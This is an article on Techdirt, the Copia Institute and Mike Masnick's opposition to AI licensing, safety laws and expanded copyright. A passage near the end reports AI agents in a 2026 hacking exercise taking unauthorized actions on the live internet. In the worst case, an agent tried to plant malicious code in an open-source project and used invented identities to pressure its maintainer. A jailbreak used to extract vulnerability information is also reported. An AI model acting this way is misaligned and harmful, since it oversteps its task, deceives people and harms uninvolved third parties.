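# Techdirt, the Copia Institute and Mike Masnick's Skepticism of AI Regulation

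## What Techdirt and the Copia Institute are, and how Masnick thinks about new technology

Techdirt is an American blog about technology, law and business that Mike Masnick started in 1997. His company, Floor64, runs both the blog and the Copia Institute, a small think tank founded in 2015. For most of their history, the two have dealt with copyright, patents, online speech and the legal duties of internet companies. In recent years, their writers have applied the same arguments to proposed laws on artificial intelligence and have opposed many of these laws, including SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to set safety rules for the largest AI models.

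Techdirt began as an email newsletter and grew into a group blog. Its regular writers include Karl Bode, who covers telecoms and media, and Glyn Moody, who writes mostly on copyright. Cathy Gellis, a lawyer, writes for both Techdirt and Copia. Masnick is still by far the main writer. In a comment under an August 2026 Techdirt post, a writer who is evidently Masnick said the archive held 86,000 posts, 53,000 of them his own. The site's best-known campaign, in 2011 and 2012, was against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that Congress dropped after mass protests. Yochai Benkler and colleagues mapped that debate in 2013 and ranked Techdirt as the most important professional media site in it, ahead of far larger outlets.

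Copia is Latin for abundance. Techdirt's *Announcing The Copia Institute* described a network of companies, internet users and policy experts that would meet, argue and then act. Leigh Beadon, a colleague of Masnick's, wrote under the post that Copia also hoped to "route around" bad policy, and gave as a model Creative Commons, whose ready-made licenses let authors share work on terms that copyright law does not offer by default. The announcement also expressed a view that recurs in the AI debate, that rules written to protect people can outlive their purpose and become roadblocks.

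Besides blog posts, Techdirt and Copia produce podcasts, research, legal briefs and games. The Techdirt Podcast reached episode 451, *Preserving The Web In The Age Of AI* (2026), in May 2026. Masnick and Ben Whitelaw host Ctrl-Alt-Speech, a weekly podcast on online speech, and Masnick also presented *Otherwise Objectionable*, a series on the history of Section 230, the internet liability law. Copia publishes case studies of difficult content-moderation decisions and occasional research, such as a report on broadband competition publicized by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that supports community networks. It also files amicus briefs, which people or groups who are not parties to a case submit to inform the court. In its game Moderator Mayhem, the player rules on a queue of reported posts against the clock, and in Trust & Safety Tycoon, the player runs the department that writes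 moderation rules for a growing social network.

### Money and interests

Techdirt says it depends heavily on its readers, who can donate, subscribe or buy merchandise, and it also takes a share of sales from a shop on the site. Its best-documented outside funding came in 2017. That January, Shiva Ayyadurai, who claims to have invented email, sued the company and two of its employees for $15 million over posts that disputed the claim. In August, Techdirt's *Now With More Free Speech Reporting* (2017) announced more than $250,000 from sponsors for reporting on threats to speech. It named Automattic, the company behind WordPress; the Charles Koch Foundation; Craigslist founder Craig Newmark's CraigConnects; and the venture capital firm Union Square Ventures. Techdirt kept full editorial control, according to a note at the end of the announcement.

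The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a partner in the project, said its own share was $70,000, with support from Newmark and Union Square. It is unclear from the two announcements whether the larger figure includes that sum. Wang (2017), who covered the deal for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quoted another outlet's description of the backers as "eclectic". They were, but at least one of them had a legal position to promote. The Charles Koch Foundation's *A commitment to digital free speech* (2017) urged policymakers not to undermine Section 230. A judge dismissed Ayyadurai's defamation claims that September, and the parties settled in 2019 without payment.

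Copia has taken corporate money too, including from Yelp, whose business of publishing customers' reviews depends on Section 230. Techdirt's About page doesn't list current sponsors. Masnick joined the board of the social network Bluesky in August 2024, and a first-person biography in his name lists the seat.

The charge that money shapes the site's positions is old. In 2012, during Oracle's suit against Google over the Android phone system, a judge ordered both companies to disclose their ties to people who had commented on the case. Google's filing named Masnick because the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group to which Google belonged, had commissioned a study from Floor64. Oracle alleged more broadly that a network of direct and indirect "influencers" promoted Google's views on intellectual property. eWeek's *Google Denies Oracle Claim That It Paid Bloggers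 in Android Java Case* reports that the people Oracle identified were the head of CCIA and a lobbyist.

In *Apparently I'm A Google Shill And I Didn't Even Know It*, Masnick answered that the study had carried CCIA's logo from the start, that his views on copyright and patents were older than Google, and that he often criticized the company. He pointed out that Oracle had also sponsored a section of Techdirt and had not listed him. This is a good answer to the claim that somebody bought his opinions, but a weaker one to the worry that funders choose which writers to support. A funder doesn't need to change a writer's mind if it can help writers it already agrees with stay in business. Without a current list of sponsors, it is hard to say how far this applies to the work on AI.

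### Section 230

Masnick's view of AI law grew out of his long defense of Section 230, the 1996 US law under which online services are generally not liable for content that others provide. In 1994 an anonymous user of a message board on Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued, and a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its boards. Another court had earlier ruled that CompuServe, a rival that did not review what people posted, was not liable. A service could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating, and Congress wanted Section 230 to solve that problem.

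Section 230 removed that incentive. Under it, Stratton Oakmont could still have sued the person who wrote the post, but not Prodigy. Prodigy could also have deleted some messages and left others up without losing its protection. The law does not cover what a service writes itself, federal crimes, or intellectual property claims, which is why copyright disputes follow separate rules. Techdirt has a direct stake in the law because its readers have left more than 1.7 million comments.

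When Masnick turns to AI, he still asks who actually did the harmful thing, and he is still suspicious of rules that make an intermediary liable for it. A company that may be liable for its users' speech will remove lawful speech to be safe. Legal fees can ruin a small publisher even in a suit it would win, as they threatened to do in the Ayyadurai case. This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company's own system produces the words.

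### The moral panic argument

A moral panic is a wave of public fear that exaggerates a threat, often a new technology or medium, and leads to calls for hasty laws. Masnick has used the idea to argue against alarm over social media and now AI, and he likes to compare the current worry to older ones about comic books or video games.

Video games illustrate the argument. Violent games spread in the United States in the early 1990s, when Americans were already worried about youth violence. After a series of school shootings later in the decade, politicians and campaigners blamed the games. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent games to minors. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in part because the state's studies showed at best a correlation between games and small effects on behavior. By then, youth arrests for violent crime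 had been falling for most of the period in which game sales grew.

On this view, the harm is usually real, but lawmakers blame the wrong cause. A new product is easy to see, and lawmakers can summon its manufacturer to a hearing. Older causes, such as poverty or a shortage of mental health care, are expensive to treat, so lawmakers regulate the product instead. The original problem remains, and the restriction falls on the many people who used the product harmlessly.

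Past panics are a good reason to ask for evidence before passing a law, including whether the harm predates the technology, whether it grew as the technology spread, and whether the proposed rule would reduce it. But they can't show that any given fear is false, because a list of past panics includes only the alarms that turned out to be overblown. It leaves out the warnings about cigarettes and leaded gasoline, which were right.

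The pattern also fits some fears about AI much better than others. Students cheated and politicians lied before chatbots existed, so a researcher can at least compare before and after. No such record exists for the fear that some future system will do what no earlier technology could, so the history of comic books is little help in judging whether that fear is justified.

### From open protocols to AI

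Masnick sees problems with large technology companies, and his remedy is to weaken their control over users by technical means. He set it out in *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Techdirt post announcing the essay, also titled *Protocols, Not Platforms*, dates the idea to nearly five years earlier. Masnick uses "platform" to mean a service that one company owns and "protocol" to mean a public standard that anyone can use to build compatible software.

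Email is the main example. Someone who dislikes Gmail can move to another provider and still write to every Gmail user, so Google has a reason to treat its users well, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people there. Masnick proposes that social media should work like email, with many companies offering competing ways into the same network. Each company would have its own filters, and users would pick the filters they want or write their own. No single company would then decide who may speak. He thinks companies decide this badly anyway, because every decision to remove something or leave it up angers some group.

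In the essay, Masnick openly explains why protocols lost the first time. Usenet, a decentralized discussion system from the early internet, changed slowly because many parties had to agree to each change. It had no central authority to deal with trolls, and hardly anyone made money from running it. Masnick expects newer technology and business models to overcome these faults, though in 2019 this was more a hope than a finding. Email shows that one provider can grow very large even with open standards, but those standards make it easier for users to leave. The essay had a practical result. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited it in December 2019 when he announced the project that became Bluesky, as Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine *Reason*.

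In March 2026 Masnick extended the idea to AI, in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web*. He recalls learning to build web pages in the 1990s by looking at the source code of pages he admired and altering it. He thinks that kind of tinkering ended because web design became too technical for casual users, and then social media gave them a box to type into, so few had a reason to learn. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software from a plain description, remove the technical obstacle. Masnick had one build him a video conferencing system on a Saturday he spent mostly putting up a fence, and he has since held staff meetings on it.

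Open protocols address the second obstacle, which the agents do not remove. An agent can read Masnick's Bluesky feed for his morning briefing because the network's open standard permits it, whereas a closed platform could withdraw access at any time. He argues that open protocols need AI tools to become more than a hobby for programmers, and that people using AI tools need open protocols to avoid being confined to platforms someone else controls. The article should have mentioned his seat on Bluesky's board.

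Some critics object that AI-written code is buggy and insecure. Masnick replies that this matters for products with millions of users and much less for a tool with one. A harder objection is that people would escape Meta only to depend on OpenAI. He answers that they can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He put these models six months to a year behind the best commercial systems and considered them already good enough for many personal tools. He concludes that AI is becoming less centralized over time and that it is important not to slow the development of open models. Much of his opposition to AI regulation follows from this concern about slowing open models. The weak point in his argument is that a few well-funded companies train most of the models he names, and they can stop giving them away.

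Two days later Anil Dash, a technologist whose writing on "good AI" Masnick had recommended in the same article, published a much darker view. In *Endgame for the Open Web*, Dash (2026) asked readers to picture OpenAI head Sam Altman holding a knife to the throat of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. Masnick and Dash are partly looking at different things, since individuals may well gain better tools while AI companies drain the public sites those tools read. Masnick worries about the sites too, but he also blames their defenses. He warned in Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* in September 2025 that barriers against AI crawlers may break much else online. Fees from AI companies would not make up for this, since he estimates that even Techdirt's 80,000 articles are worth very little to a system that learns from billions of items.

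### How Masnick uses AI himself

Masnick is skeptical of AI laws but not hostile to AI, which he has used on Techdirt for years. In an April 2024 Techdirt post that dismissed most uses of generative AI in very crude terms, he said he wrote his articles himself, then used Lex, a commercial writing program, to critique them before human editors read them. Lex scored each draft from 0 to 3 on six points, such as whether the article made the strongest possible argument. He cared little about two of the points, humor and the chance of going viral, but kept them partly to test whether the program would give him low marks or only praise.

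Masnick says he will not have AI write Techdirt posts, but in February 2026 he tried it as a test. He gave an AI system a court ruling, earlier Techdirt coverage of the judge, ten of his favorite articles, a guide to his style and a long prompt. In *How Close Can AI Get To Writing A Techdirt Post?*, he called the draft "not bad", but said that its ending was weak and that editing it would probably have used up any time saved. His account in the August Techdirt post was much harsher than the one he gave at the time. There he said he had concluded that AI "absolutely could not" write a passable article.

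The August post also describes the tool he now uses, which he built with coding agents to replace Lex. He writes the full draft, then the tool reviews it, compares it with his sources and flags rambling passages. One component is used only to attack his argument. Techdirt reproduced its comments on a draft about a ruling on mail-in ballots, which identified his paragraph of empirical evidence as the weakest part and recommended adding hard numbers. He accepts or rejects the suggestions, rewrites, and passes the article to a human colleague. Masnick calls the tool "trained" on his writing, and readers asked what that meant. Since he can switch it between Claude, Google's Gemma and other models, the tailoring probably comes from the instructions and samples he supplies.

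Some of those readers dislike even this much. One regular commenter argued that a language model makes every writer's work more average and less distinctive. Masnick answered that he had told the tool not to change his tone, and that it works as a human editor would.

He also criticizes enthusiasts. In a June 2026 Techdirt post he attacked chief executives who order their staff to use AI, or who build a prototype in an afternoon and decide they need fewer people. He wrote that a prototype leaves out the security, legal and accessibility work that executives rarely see, and that nobody forced to use these tools will learn to use them well. He expects companies that lay off large numbers of workers because of AI to regret it fairly soon. He gives reasons for this forecast but no figures.

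## Why they oppose licensing and safety rules for advanced AI

### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

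The case behind both documents is roughly that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want, and that a mistake might be impossible to undo. Each of these claims is open to dispute, but Techdirt's writers mostly criticized other things.

Masnick responded to the pause letter on April 11, in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*. He thought it an improvement that people in the industry were considering consequences at all, but complained that they ignored harms algorithms were already causing, such as lengthening criminal sentences based on unknown inputs. He also said their scenarios kept returning to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, and he doubted its relevance to the real world. He expected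 rules based on these fears to hand AI to a few companies that call themselves trustworthy. He compared this to the privacy debate after Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Lawmakers then asked Facebook to guard people's data better instead of giving people control of it.

The point about handing AI to a few companies is a real objection to a policy, but the other two don't answer the case for catastrophic risk. The injustice of today's sentencing software doesn't rule out danger from a future system. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist whom Masnick quoted in support, acknowledged this when he called the worries "valid long-term concerns" that people kept using to divert attention from present harms. One reader objected under the post that Masnick never explained why anyone expects a disaster, and so never had to show why it was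 improbable.

Techdirt also ran two much harsher guest posts by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from April 2023, is mostly about motives. Weiss-Blatt argued that OpenAI's Sam Altman talks about danger because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. She thought Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on AI risk, were selling the panic itself. Her list of the traits of an "AI doomer" includes making up scenarios, offering no evidence and having read too much science fiction. She also accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, because he had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He meant this as a way for states to enforce an international ban, which is extreme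 but different from a call to bomb data centers.

Her second post, Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, is about funding. By her figures, Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's money, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation tied to the effective altruism movement, supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's. She wrote that the movement had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014.

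These figures help explain how the idea spread so fast, but they aren't evidence that it is wrong. Masnick answered Oracle that he had held his opinions since before Google existed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reply similarly, since both wrote about dangerous AI years before most of this money arrived. The marketing theory also doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants the companies to shut down their largest projects.

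Weiss-Blatt's complaint about evidence is better. The pause letter relied on rhetorical questions and did not weigh the downsides of a pause. A reader replied that nobody can produce evidence about a system that hasn't been built, which leaves analogy and logic. This is a disagreement about the burden of proof. Lawmakers who wait for a demonstrated harm will act too late to prevent an irreversible one, but they could justify almost any rule if a possible harm were enough. Neither writer said in these posts what evidence would persuade them.

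### The moat argument

In May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate. According to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*, he proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

Masnick answered the following week in Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. A moat, in business slang, is a barrier that protects an established company from new competitors. As evidence that OpenAI lacked one, Masnick cited a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer who thought open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. If OpenAI's technology gave it no lasting advantage, a law might provide one. Masnick noted that Mark Zuckerberg had also invited regulation once Facebook was big.

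Licensing protects large companies from competition because much of its cost is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors and time to wait for approval however many customers it has, and a large company can spread the expense over far more revenue. Open-weight developers also can't promise a regulator that they will monitor or withdraw a model that other people have already downloaded. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that the leading companies could use the rules to slow competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. Altman's proposal partly addressed this by exempting models below a threshold, but he did not say where the threshold would be.

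Masnick conceded that some rules might be necessary. His argument is a good reason to ask who would pay for a given rule, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

The companies' later record is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill discussed below. In 2025, according to the news report *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the Trump administration to block state AI laws. Companies that saw regulation mainly as protection from competitors would have had little reason to oppose these laws. They may want only the rules they write themselves, but then the theory fits both support for regulation and opposition to it.

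In June 2026 Masnick made the same charge against Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, had just published a plan for how the government should regulate AI. In Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), he described the company as walking a tightrope while asking Washington for a regulatory moat. He went further in July, after Nvidia organized a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic, which has never released such a model, didn't sign. Masnick's headline accused it of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic would certainly gain if its free competitors got worse. But people who sincerely worry about models that nobody can recall would likely take the same position, so Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't settle what its motive is.

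### SB 1047 and its successor

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and California's legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It defined these as models whose training cost at least $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *California's Governor Just Vetoed Its Controversial AI Bill*.

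Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could cause "critical harm", and keep the ability to shut it down. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. A developer that failed to take "reasonable care" could have been liable for the resulting damage. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

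In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus lamented the amendments that had weakened the bill that August. They took away the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, dropped a proposed state agency, and removed the requirement that companies certify their testing under penalty of perjury.

Critics still feared that the bill would harm open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that the threat of liability might discourage Meta from releasing them, which would hurt startups that can't afford to train their own. Brooks (2024), head of public policy at the image-generator company Stability AI, made a similar case in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Wiener said that he supported open source, and he had amended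 the bill so that the duty to shut a model down covered only copies under the developer's control. Liability was harder to resolve by amendment, since it is unclear what reasonable care requires of a company that gives its model to everyone.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Masnick welcomed the veto in Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, and said the site had written about the bill only once before because a veto always seemed likely. He thought the bill targeted the wrong things, had little to do with how innovation works, and "assumed that fairy tales and moral panics were legitimate concerns". He also doubted that bureaucracy could prevent bad results. He thought many people regretted not regulating social media sooner and were overcorrecting with AI.

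Masnick also wrote that some of his fellow opponents had gone "a little overboard" about how terrible the bill would be. Newsom had argued that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Masnick did not think this was the bill's main problem and preferred Newsom's other argument, that rules for such a new technology must be adaptable.

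The bill's supporters objected most to the idea that they had made the danger up. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office points to the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and calls any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Experts were less united than this implies. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, considered the risk of rogue AI significantly overstated.

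Supporters also said the bill required little. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would test for dangerous capabilities, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that SB 1047 would simply have made these promises binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the veto message line by line on his blog thezvi, summarized most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it. This is a good reply to the charge of heavy bureaucracy, and Masnick's post didn't discuss the bill's provisions in enough detail to answer it.

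Masnick ended by predicting a new version the next year, and Wiener did introduce one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to build in a shutdown, and it adds no new liability for catastrophic harm. Jankowski, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this narrower design will last longer because it addresses Newsom's objections. The warning of "something worse" in the headline was wrong about SB 53, at least by Masnick's own standards.

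Newsom's point about smaller models, which Masnick dismissed, deserved more consideration. A count of operations measures how much computing a developer used, but only roughly indicates what the model can do. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold can match an older one above it. The bill did let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027. SB 53 also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, though it applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

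Lawmakers could set the compute threshold lower, as the European Union did. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Masnick's veto post doesn't discuss the Act, but his objection to regulating out of fear would also apply to its rules for large models. A lower threshold covers more efficient models but also more small developers, which worsens the moat problem. A revenue test would reduce that problem but miss a dangerous model from a small company.

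### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government. His administration also created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

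In Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (May 2026), Masnick called this policy "incredibly light touch" and mocked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for having described it as tyranny. Masnick didn't like the policy either, and judged the outcome "kinda meh". He also described it as voluntary, which is only partly right. Companies could decline the testing, but the order made reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

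In July 2025 Trump issued an AI Action Plan that favored fast construction, fewer rules and open-weight models. Fortune (2025) called it a victory for "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, over the people who had worked on ethics and safety under Biden. A separate order against "woke AI" told federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of neutrality. Although the plan supported open models, Masnick said in the May 2026 post that much of it was about the culture war, and that stopping "woke" AI looked like suppression of speech.

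The next dispute was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose, having passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. Many news outlets ran headlines saying that Trump had blocked state laws. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025), Masnick replied that an executive order is a memo to federal employees and that only Congress could block state laws. The order itself said the administration "must act with the Congress".

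Masnick mostly agreed with the executive order's aim, because he thought a single federal solution would be much better than a collection of possibly conflicting state rules. But he doubted that this Congress could write one, and he thought the administration's legal theory could backfire. The administration planned to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. If the Supreme Court accepted that, the same reasoning could strike down state laws on social media and age verification, which both parties have passed and Masnick dislikes. He was right about the limits of an executive order, although a state may still drop a law to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of federal money. He called the order's threat to withhold some broadband funds extortion.

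By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, was considering a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence to oversee it. Masnick thought that would be much worse than having technical staff at NIST run standardized tests. In June Trump signed an order that set up a nominally voluntary testing program, and then on June 12 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

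The controls barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. Since the company didn't know which of its customers were foreign, it shut off access for everyone. Masnick was trying out Fable when it was shut off. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, had prompted the controls. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had used it to obtain information about a few software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that these were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

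Masnick attributed this to power and access. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he argued that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had never cared much about AI policy and liked Trump because he returned their calls. However, Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that other AI executives who had backed deregulation now considered Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

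Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, thought instead that AI had become so capable that the old warnings were starting to come true. Masnick reported this explanation but set it aside as "the charitable read". His account of what investors want may be correct, but it doesn't address Ball's point. Officials can want more power and also be reacting to a real change in what the models can do.

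The shutdown does support his long-standing fear of giving governments control over technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports critics' worry that officials will refuse to approve models they consider "woke", or demand favors in return for approval. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, quoted in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), thought that taking down Anthropic had become a priority for the administration. But Ball complained mainly that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get approval. A statute with published duties and a right to go to court would have protected Anthropic better, so the episode is a better argument against unchecked discretion than against safety laws.

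### Whether Masnick's view of the risk has changed

The "fairy tales" that SB 1047 covered included AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure. Techdirt itself warned of something close to this in *AI And Cybersecurity* (April 2026), which discusses an early version of Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had given more than 40 technology companies early access so they could repair their software. The post expresses concern about the dentists, hospitals and town governments that can't keep up, and calls the risk to national cybersecurity "greater than we have ever before contended with".

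Cathy Gellis wrote that post, so it isn't evidence that Masnick changed his mind. She wanted governments to disclose the flaws they hoard and copyright law to stop hindering people who repair old software, but she didn't ask for licenses.

A more troubling case came in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet, according to the institute's first report, quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who caught it.

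The agents had access to the live internet, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which took the other two actions, ran with its safeguards against misuse disabled. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent incidents of this kind on faulty test environments that old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress require companies to report such incidents. Better isolation would have protected the maintainer, but the lack of it does not explain why the model attacked a stranger when its task was to solve a puzzle. None of this is evidence of coming extinction, but it makes the more modest dangers that SB 1047 addressed hard to dismiss as fairy tales.

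Masnick's posts from May to July 2026 show that his views have changed somewhat on policy but very little on risk. He now treats the modest government testing of the Biden years as tolerable, though mainly in comparison with what Trump replaced it with. In June he wrote that people in the industry had told him Mythos was "good and useful, but it's not magical", and he guessed that Anthropic's warnings about it were somewhere between hype and proper caution. This is milder than his language in 2024. He wrote all of these posts before the institute published its findings, so they don't show his view of those findings.

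## Why they oppose wider copyright over AI

Techdirt's writers have long opposed what they call copyright maximalism, the view that copyright should cover ever more uses and kinds of work. When authors, artists and publishers began suing AI companies over training, Techdirt and the Copia Institute sided with the companies on the main legal question.

### The argument that training is reading

To train a language model, a developer first copies text into a training set. The model then repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, when it is wrong. Most of the lawsuits are about the initial copying, and the finished model's output raises separate questions.

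In *Comment of the Copia Institute*, submitted to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, Cathy Gellis argued that training is reading, done by software on behalf of the people who build the system. Copyright gives authors control over copying and performing their works but not over reading them. She compared training to a screen reader, which reads text aloud to blind people. Someone allowed to read one book this way is allowed to read many, and she thinks training only extends this. Copia added in a reply comment, described in Techdirt's *The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office Again*, that the law doesn't punish people for reading a lot or for playing an LP too fast.

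Most defenders of AI training rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Gellis accepted that defense only as a fallback. She wrote that calling training a fair use already implies that reading with a tool could infringe copyright.

The comparison is weaker than she suggests. A screen reader reads a book to one person without keeping a copy, whereas an AI developer copies the whole book and uses it to build a product that can write. The Copyright Office later rejected the analogy with human learning, according to a forum summary titled *U.S. Copyright Office releases AI fair use report amid leadership upheaval*.

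A second argument, that copyright protects the words of a book but not its facts, ideas or style, has stronger legal support. Anyone may write terse stories about fishing in the manner of Hemingway. A November 2024 Techdirt post, quoted in onut's *AI and Copyright* (2024), rejected the label "plagiarism machines" because it implies that AI systems copy everything and hand out snippets. That objection is fair for most output, but models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text almost word for word, and the rule about style is no defense when they do.

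The third argument, about competition, repeats the moat argument. Techdirt often republishes posts by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In one of them, *Copyright Kills Competition* (2026), Tori Noble argued that if developers needed licenses for millions of works, only the largest companies could afford to build a model. Noble also doubted that artists would get the money. In earlier licensing deals, one music label reportedly received over $400 million from Google, and the biggest labels together got 18% of Spotify, but little of this wealth reached artists.

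Rights holders reply that licensing helps AI too. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents them, warned that if people lose the incentive to create, future models will have to learn from more and more synthetic text.

### Fair use, applied to a novel

Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. Suppose a company buys one of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton romances, scans it, and trains a model on it and millions of other books.

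Judges first consider the purpose and character of the use. The company wants to build software, not to give people Quinn's story to read, and courts call this change of purpose "transformative". That favors the company, though its profit motive counts somewhat against it. The second factor, the nature of the work, favors Quinn, because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. The third factor is how much the company took. It took the whole book, but judges also ask whether it needed to and how much of the text reaches the public.

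The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the novel. Quinn will lose sales if the model prints out whole chapters on request. She may also lose sales if it writes other romances about dukes, but judges disagree about whether losses to books that contain none of her sentences count. Congress wrote this factor into the statute, though Masnick thinks the market shouldn't be a factor at all.

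### What the courts have decided

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on similar facts. In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held it to be fair use. He also allowed the company to buy printed books, scan them and destroy the originals. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate sites and keeping them as a permanent library. IPWatchdog (2025) quotes his finding that the company set out to collect "all the books in the world" and kept them even after deciding not to train on them again.

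In Techdirt's *Judge Alsup*, Masnick welcomed the result on training as correct, though he would have preferred a ruling that learning from a lawfully bought book doesn't involve copyright at all. He found the part about the library close to reasonable but worried that it could threaten search engines and the Internet Archive, which also store copies of whatever they find. One reader pointed out a limit the post had missed: the authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books and had accepted the comparison with human learning, which made their case on market harm very weak.

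Masnick also predicted that Anthropic would settle over the pirated copies, because the law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The deal covered roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each, four times the legal minimum. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, as Masnick had expected. By default, authors and trade publishers split the payments equally, so in this case copyright money did reach writers, contrary to Noble's general warning. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training.

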